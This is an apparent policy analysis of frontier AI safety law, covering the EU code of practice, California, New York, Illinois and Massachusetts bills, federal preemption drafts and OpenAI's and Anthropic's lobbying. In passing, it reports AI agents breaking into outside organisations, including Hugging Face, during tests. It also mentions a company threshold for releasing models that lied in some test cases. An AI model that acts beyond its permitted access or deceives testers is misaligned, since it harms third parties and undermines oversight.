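Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found none. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. If nobody suitable responds, the company can proceed but must allow for the extra uncertainty. These evaluators examine the model, whereas the yearly audits in SB 1047 would have examined whether the company was following its own protocol.

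Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

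The code does not ban a company from weakening its framework, but the revised version must still be state of the art. For every change, the company must write a changelog, published or confidential, explaining how and why the framework changed, and must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. California also requires companies to explain changes but sets no standard that the revised framework must meet.

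| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company sets and publishes them | Company sets them and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Model with unacceptable risk | No ban | Company may not proceed |
| Outside evaluators | Company discloses how it uses them | Required, with two exceptions |
| Report to the regulator | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Full report on each new model, usually before release |
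| What the public sees | The framework and basic facts about each model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Cyberattack by a model | Report only if it fits one of four narrow definitions | Report a serious breach within five days |

The public therefore learns less under the code than under SB 53, and officials in Europe have to do much of the checking that a watchdog such as the Midas Project can do in California.

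The EU code and company safety frameworks now borrow from each other. METR (2025), whose proposal started the company frameworks, released a sample framework that draws mainly on the code and secondarily on common company practice and SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### How good was the template?

In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered governance and how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%.

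The 52% is the more useful number for judging a law, because it is the score a law would get if legislators copied the best clause on every point. That is 44 points above the lowest company and 17 above the highest, but still far from what SaferAI considers good risk management. The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and they cover only what companies wrote, so they don't show whether companies followed it. Some methods from older industries may also be hard to apply to AI, because nobody has decades of accident data on frontier models.

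SaferAI found that nearly all the frameworks failed to set numerical limits on the risk companies would tolerate, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and to include a systematic search for unknown risks. The code partly closes the last two gaps by requiring a structured search for risks beyond the main four, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and a halt when risks are unacceptable. It does not require numerical limits. A company can express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", so it can follow the code without stating what chance of a catastrophe it accepts.

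The code also includes some governance rules from outside AI. For instance, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these rules to best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist for applying them.

### Who signed and what the others must show

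*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version listed 28, but the companies no longer listed are small firms, not frontier developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

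A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties, because those duties come from the Act. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect some patience, since the AI Office accepted in the Commission's *General FAQ* that they might need time to carry out all the measures, especially on cybersecurity.

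### Too close to industry, or too demanding?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. Providers had their own workshops, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, did little to counter this impression. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

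The best defense of giving providers access to the drafting is that they must carry out the measures, and that independent experts wrote the text. The process was also much more open than a company writing its own framework. The changes between drafts are consistent with industry pressure, but also with the drafters' stated aim of simplifying. The final text kept duties that providers had little commercial reason to want, such as outside evaluation and unredacted reports. On balance, the access probably softened the code without reducing it to what companies already did.

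Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code includes measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. He had a point about outside evaluation. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but its recitals mention internal and independent external testing as alternatives, whereas the code normally requires both.

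The Commission can answer that nobody has to sign, but this is less reassuring if officials judge every company by the code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. In practice, the code may therefore raise the minimum standard for companies that rejected it, which is good for safety but strengthens Kaplan's objection.

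### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, did not delay enforcement for general models.

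The possible EU fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. In the earlier example of a $5 million safeguard, a single fine would have to exceed $50 million to make the safeguard worth keeping. The EU maximum exceeds that for any company with turnover above about $1.7 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Regulators rarely impose the maximum.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after their models had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human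 direction’*.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. California's emergency office decided that the same attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, whose reporting rule is less strict.

Penalising anyone for the attack may be harder. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The code applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, so OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risks that the Commission may be unable to punish them for neglecting under the Act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because one of the two models had already been released.

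By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investigations could begin in December or January. It also reports a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Checking those replies will take expertise that the AI Office is short of. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. They wrote that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves,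 according to a summary of their letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

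## New York, Illinois and Massachusetts: one template, two company strategies

SB 53 left other states free to regulate frontier AI, and by July 2026 two had passed laws modelled on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the "same core regulatory template". The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a stricter bill, which is still in negotiation. In lobbying over these bills, OpenAI wanted each state to match the ones before it, while Anthropic backed increasingly demanding bills.

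### New York's bill, before and after the governor

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, six months before California enacted SB 53. His original bill required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill that June. The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit clause, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit among the provisions that Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed.

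That version was still much stricter than SB 53. A large developer had to put safeguards in place before releasing a frontier model, and could not release one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could ask a court for an order as well as a fine.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors can sign a bill in exchange for legislators' agreement to amend it later. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if she could not substitute that law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE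 Act)* (2026). She and the legislators reached a deal in December 2025, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the governor's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
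| Size of the harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to write further rules | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The change in who is covered narrows the law in some ways and widens it in others. A company that spent $150 million training a frontier model and earns $100 million a year would have had every duty under the June text, but has only the lighter ones under the amended act. Route Fifty notes that the original test would also have reached Chinese developers with low revenue. The June text excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, however much computing they used, unless they were smaller models trained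 to match a frontier model, a technique called distillation, at a cost of more than $5 million. The amended act has no cost test, which will matter more as computing gets cheaper, but it also drops the clause on distilled models.

Legislators also won some provisions that California's law lacks. Companies must report an incident within three days instead of 15, starting once they reasonably believe it has happened. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks, while California's must describe how it approaches them. The new office can add reporting and publication requirements without another vote, the kind of power that Arnold and Llerena wanted California to give an agency. This power is probably New York's most valuable addition in the long run, though a future governor could leave it unused.

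Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* records that Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. OpenAI had wanted the same thing. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said OpenAI had weakened the RAISE Act by pressing Hochul to follow California. Neither man is neutral, since lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53. But they are on opposite sides, and both say OpenAI shaped New York's law through Hochul. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had shaped his decisions,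 and Hochul's did not comment.

New York is the clearest case so far of an AI template displacing a stricter rule, because SB 53's wording replaced a release ban that the legislature had already approved. Without SB 53, however, Hochul might have vetoed the June text, leaving the state with no law at all. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the other sponsor, said the outcome showed that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". The amended act goes further than SB 53 on reporting and rule-making, but not on the release of dangerous models.

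### A safety report as a legal shield

In spring 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have used the same kind of document for a different purpose. It would have given developers immunity from lawsuits if they published a safety plan, but would not have required them to publish one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected a developer from liability to victims for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model's risks. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from an AI system committing crimes without meaningful human involvement.

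Developers could have met these conditions easily. The protocol needed only high-level summaries, with thresholds chosen by the developer and an "illustrative summary" of what the developer might do if those thresholds were reached. The bill's deemed-compliance clauses also let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU code or by letting a federal agency test its models. Another of these clauses accepted compliance with "another state's substantially similar" framework, so a company that obeyed SB 53 could arguably have claimed immunity in Illinois.

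Suppose a developer follows its protocol but omits a cheap safeguard that any careful competitor would have used, and its model then helps someone make a nerve agent. If the attack kills 60 people, their families can sue for negligence, but if it kills 600, SB 3444 would have required the families to prove recklessness. The bill would therefore have sharply reduced the developer's legal exposure once a disaster became large enough.

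OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, said transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). In the same article, the law professor Anat Lior explained that developers of highly dangerous technology are usually liable whether or not they were at fault.

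By April 2026, SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish documents very similar to those the Illinois safe harbour would have rewarded. Illinois would therefore have given up its residents' right to sue for negligence and received little in return. A safe harbour can be reasonable where the law does not require companies to publish such documents, since the reward can persuade them to do so.

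This episode shows the difference between the two companies more clearly than any other. Both supported published safety plans, but they disagreed about what a company should get in return for publishing one. Anthropic's opposition went against its narrow legal interest, because it would also have benefited from the shield. Experts told Munis the bill was unlikely to pass, however, so neither company risked much by taking its position. OpenAI has since disavowed the shield, and in May it endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315.

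### Who hires the auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It closely follows the structure of California's SB 53 and adds a yearly outside audit, which California's legislators had removed from their bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begins in 2028. California's abandoned version would have begun in 2030. Fines are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them. Like SB 53, the act restricts local governments, reserving AI regulation to the state.

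The audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework unnoticed, but it does not test whether the framework is adequate. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors check that companies comply with their own standards. If xAI had kept its 2025 rule of releasing models that lied in fewer than half of the test cases, an Illinois auditor would have checked the figures and passed the company if it had followed that rule.

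The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from one developer and expects to be rehired for four more years. If a critical report adds a one in four chance of losing the client, writing it costs the auditor $1 million on average. Very few companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million, so the client would be hard to replace. An auditor known for approving everything may lose credibility, but that penalty comes later and is less certain.

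SB 315 is still strong evidence against the view that SB 53 set the limit of what states could pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. The NYU centre reports that the bill passed despite fierce opposition from the technology lobby, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join that opposition.

### Massachusetts would test the models

The Massachusetts proposal addresses the weakness in the Illinois audit. It includes a similar yearly compliance check but would also require large developers to hire outsiders to judge how dangerous their models are, regardless of the developers' own frameworks.

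The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require developers to publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days and undergo an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. Evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would assess each kind of catastrophic risk, consider whether the models can automate AI research, and publish a report stating whether they disagree with the company's conclusions.

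The amendment would also let a developer pay evaluators only if the state had not arranged other funding, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Evaluators would have to disclose their other recent work for the developer. The attorney general could rate them on the rigour of their work, so a lenient evaluator would risk a poor public rating.

Even so, the state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). State privacy law developed similarly. States that copied Virginia's law added many duties over time but never a general right for individuals to sue. On frontier AI, Illinois restored the audits, and Massachusetts may add evaluations, but the release ban in the vetoed California bill and New York's June text has not come back.

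OpenAI's head of US state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. This makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because the state sets the standards for a car inspection, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether companies have followed safety plans they wrote themselves. Fowler's more serious objection was that the reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear.

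Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), argued in comments on an earlier version that no recognised standards or licences exist for AI auditors, so the audits could become "process for process's sake". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more favourable to outside assessment, arguing that it could reduce conflicts of interest, but agrees that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. The Massachusetts text gives the attorney general a year to publish the required standards for evaluators. Evaluations could begin in January 2027, so the first evaluators might work without any official standards.

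Massachusetts may never enact the proposed frontier AI rules. The Senate passed the bill containing them on 24 July, but the House version has no such rules. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported on 6 December that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a compromise since 30 July. If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill fails.

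California has begun to build the market for auditors that the trade associations said was missing. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed two laws in September 2026: SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As described there, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so California still has no general duty to have frontier models audited. Illinois does have that duty, and companies there could use the auditors on California's register, which would fill a gap in Illinois's law.

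### "Mirror each other": OpenAI's strategy

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". Lehane told Politico that the aim was for big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", and that he modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws. He thought regulation was coming in these states anyway, so the only question was "what kind". Amazon had reasoned similarly about privacy law in 2018.

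In the July post *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed three core elements for every state: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that adding more risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that would take developers' resources away from safety. He also argued that states lack the expertise and classified information to review models for national security risks, so the federal government should do those reviews.

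Similar rules save companies money, and a start-up has fewer lawyers than OpenAI to deal with different ones. But states could make their rules uniform by copying Massachusetts just as well as by copying Illinois, so the case for uniformity doesn't determine how strict the rules should be. The argument about expertise is somewhat persuasive, although the Massachusetts evaluators would be outside specialists, not state officials.

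| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Opposed | Endorsed |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Backed, later disavowed the shield | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Did not join the lobby against it |
| Massachusetts evaluations (2026) | Asked the state to copy Illinois | Backed |

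OpenAI's record up to May 2026 fits the self-interested explanation well. The company resisted both California bills, pressed for the weaker text in New York, and supported a shield against lawsuits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund a network of political groups that spent well over $1 million against Bores's campaign for Congress. Groups backed by Meta and Google also spent $10.7 million on California legislative races.

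OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits fits less well. A company that wanted only the lightest uniform rule would have asked Illinois to copy California and New York, neither of which requires audits. Calvin said he had expected that, and called the endorsement a "deliberate reset". Audits of its own framework would cost a firm of OpenAI's size little, so it may also have supported them to improve its reputation. OpenAI's preferred national standard now includes an audit requirement that it did not include a year earlier.

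In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and asked Massachusetts to weaken its proposal. According to a report summarised in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026), OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and the bill's sponsor on 18 and 19 August, asking them to follow Illinois. The two requests would be consistent if OpenAI wanted to bring every state to about the Illinois level. That would help in states with weaker laws or none, but would hold back any state ready to go further.

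### Backing the stricter bill: Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic also supports a federal standard, but it has urged states to regulate more strictly until one exists, according to Ryan. It endorsed SB 53, and in Illinois it supported SB 3261, which combined public safety plans with liability for harm to children. It calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

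Anthropic's stated reason is public safety and accountability. Its self-interested reason is that strict rules can burden its competitors more than they burden Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had promised in February 2026 to publish regular risk reports, so a Massachusetts law requiring them would oblige its rivals to do what it had already decided to do. The law would also help Anthropic because its reputation for caution attracts customers and staff.

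Anthropic was previously more cautious about regulation than its recent endorsements suggest. It sought to soften SB 1047, and its own proposed transparency framework omitted security for model weights. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to hold back training until safeguards were ready. That decision is consistent with either a sincere or a commercial motive for supporting regulation, because a company that would lose ground to competitors by being careful alone has both reasons to want everyone bound by the same rules.

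The evaluations are harder to explain by self-interest alone. Outsiders would examine Anthropic's best models at least three times a year and could publicly contradict its risk reports, and any delay would affect its releases as well as its rivals'. If Anthropic had wanted only to bind its competitors to its current practice, it could have supported just the risk reports. But it has not yet had to accept any of these constraints, and if the negotiators drop the evaluations in January, it will have earned credit for supporting them without undergoing one under the law.

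## One federal text, three preemption clauses, and a voluntary accord

Congress could end the competition between state AI laws by barring states from regulating AI. OpenAI proposed something close to this in comments to the White House in March 2025, six months before California enacted SB 53. Companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing their models would have received relief from state AI laws. States would have lost the power to regulate, and the companies would have taken on no legal duties in return.

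Republicans in Congress then tried to stop state AI laws without offering even that exchange, by adding a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. A compromise shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

President Trump kept pressing that November, demanding "one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

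Bills that had not yet passed were easier to stop. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No statute or court ruling blocked the bill. Fiefia has since won a seat in that Senate by defeating a sitting senator, so he may get another chance.

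### California's text in a federal draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a researcher on AI law, describes the draft as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted real duties for AI companies and Trahan accepted a broad bar on state laws. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to act.

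Bullock finds that the draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from SB 53. Both texts require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and both list ten topics that it must cover. The federal list covers nine of California's ten, splitting the item on risk thresholds in two and omitting the one on applying safeguards in response to test results. The omission may matter little, because the draft's definition of a framework still mentions reducing risk. Companies started the practice in 2023, California wrote it into law, and the federal draft then adapted California's version.

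The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would also let the Commerce Department write rules on the "minimum quality" of frameworks and on the thresholds in them, provisions that no state has. Bullock cites xAI's framework as one that satisfies California's law but tells readers little.

Outside auditors would need a federal licence and would visit large developers twice a year. They would check compliance, as in Illinois, and also judge whether a company's framework is good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. In exchange, licensed auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

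The auditors' test is looser than it sounds. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a developer expects $20 billion of benefits from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to argue that a 1% chance of such a disaster was reasonable. Bullock adds that the draft does not clearly penalise a company that hires an auditor, gives the auditor access to its files and then ignores the advice.

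The draft is stricter than SB 53 on reporting. It counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. In the earlier example of a $5 million safeguard, the expected maximum fine would exceed the saving if a breach lasted more than 50 days. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the daily fines less significant, since state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

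### What changed in July

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the framework and the licensed auditors but measures companies by their spending on AI as well as their revenue.

| | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
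|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
| Reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Check that the company follows its framework | Twice a year | Yearly |
| Check that the framework is adequate | Twice a year | At least every six months, only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
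| Stopping a dangerous model | No specific power | Commerce Department can issue emergency orders |

A company that has spent $2 billion on training but earned little so far would not need a framework under SB 53 until its yearly revenue passed $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need one once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent only $700 million on AI in three years would need a framework in California but not under the federal bill.

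The emergency power comes closer than anything else in these texts to the release ban in SB 1047 and New York's original bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. SB 1047 would have required the developer to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to notice the danger and prove that it is imminent. Auditors who find such a danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, which makes the government more likely to notice it.

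### Three preemption clauses

The June draft's bar on state laws is much wider than the duties it imposes. Its framework and audit requirements would apply only to the largest developers of the most powerful models, but no state could have a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft makes exceptions for laws that apply to everyone, for ordinary lawsuits, and for rules on what happens once a model is released. California's November suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so the state could still have brought it.

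The draft's bar on state framework laws and its new federal duties would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but the main duties would start a year later than the bar. If the president had signed the draft in January 2027, states would have lost their framework laws at once, while companies would have had until January 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. The bar and the duties would both have ended in January 2030, so companies would have had a three-year break from state framework laws in return for two years of the main federal duties.

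The FRONTIER Act's clause stays closer to the bill's own subject. According to the summary from Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchasing. The summary lists no expiry date. It also leaves unclear whether existing state laws would survive. The word "new" suggests that SB 53 would, but the summary describes the clause as aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

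In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, making the federal text a minimum standard.

Much would depend on these clauses if, in 2027, a state required every large frontier developer to have an outside auditor check every three months that it is following its safety framework. Illinois will require such a check once a year from 2028.

The June draft would almost certainly bar the quarterly audit. A safety framework governs how a company trains and tests a model before release, and the draft counts both as development. The state might try to rewrite the law to make four audits a year a condition of offering a model there. Bullock doubts that this would work, citing a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states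 regulate. The state could probably still audit what companies do after release, such as how they watch for misuse. If Congress did nothing, the state could bring back the full audit in 2030.

The FRONTIER Act would bar the quarterly audit more simply, because outside auditing is one of the three matters it would stop states from regulating. It would bar the audit even if the state limited it to released models. The state could not raise the federal standard, but its attorney general could still opt in to receive federal audit reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

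Under Trahan's revision, the audit would survive if it counted as stronger than the federal rule. It probably would, because the company would undergo it in addition to the federal checks. The comparison would be harder if a state required companies to publish test results that federal law lets them redact for security reasons. Supporters would call that law stronger because it informs the public, while opponents would call it weaker because it also informs attackers.

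| Imagined state law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly outside audit | Barred for three years | Barred, with no expiry date listed | Survives if stronger |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Barred for three years | Possibly allowed, since it is not among the three matters | Survives if stronger |
| Safety rules for training small models | Barred for three years | Probably allowed | Depends on what the federal rule is compared with |

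The release ban could still fail under the FRONTIER Act if a court inferred that the federal emergency power left no room for it.

### Why a good federal text could still be a net loss

Bullock wrote before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. He considered the June draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but concluded that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

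His praise is about the government's capacity to regulate. He expects that if AI became a serious threat to national security, only the federal government could regulate it competently, and that an agency would need years to build the expertise. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but has no power to write any, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency that licenses auditors could stop that competition.

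He objects that the bar would cancel even laws that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. These could include Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps rules on chatbots for children. He thinks the greater loss would be the stricter laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as risks grow, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

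The answer therefore depends on how quickly states would have moved. Suppose state laws require four safety measures today and would add one a year. They would require five measures in the first year, six in the second and seven in the third, which add up to 18. A federal law with six measures also reaches 18 over three years. But if the federal measures start only in the second year, they add up to 12, and the federal law would need nine measures to match the states. If states added nothing, the federal law would look much better.

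The evidence from 2026 for Bullock's forecast is mixed. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and Massachusetts may add independent evaluations, which supports the forecast. But New York's governor replaced a stricter bill with California's text, and Utah's bill died. Bullock also worries that Congress would keep the 2026 rules in place indefinitely. The three-year limit addresses that worry, although companies used to one set of rules would lobby hard to renew the bar.

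He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It still prevents states from going further on those subjects, so whether it is a good bargain depends on how well the Commerce Department writes and enforces the rules. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical about AI safety.

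### The case for one rule

Supporters of a single standard want companies to answer to one set of rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among Obernolte and Trahan's reasons for the June draft. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that national consistency would support innovation.

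Differing state laws have placed little burden on companies so far, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same text. A company that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can comply with both by reporting to each within 72 hours. The argument for preemption is stronger for future laws. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if Massachusetts requires evaluations every 120 days, their cost and any delays affect users everywhere. Voters in other states would be affected by a law that nobody they elected had voted for. That is a fair complaint about federalism in general, but it applies equally to a weak national rule that binds states whose voters wanted a stronger one.

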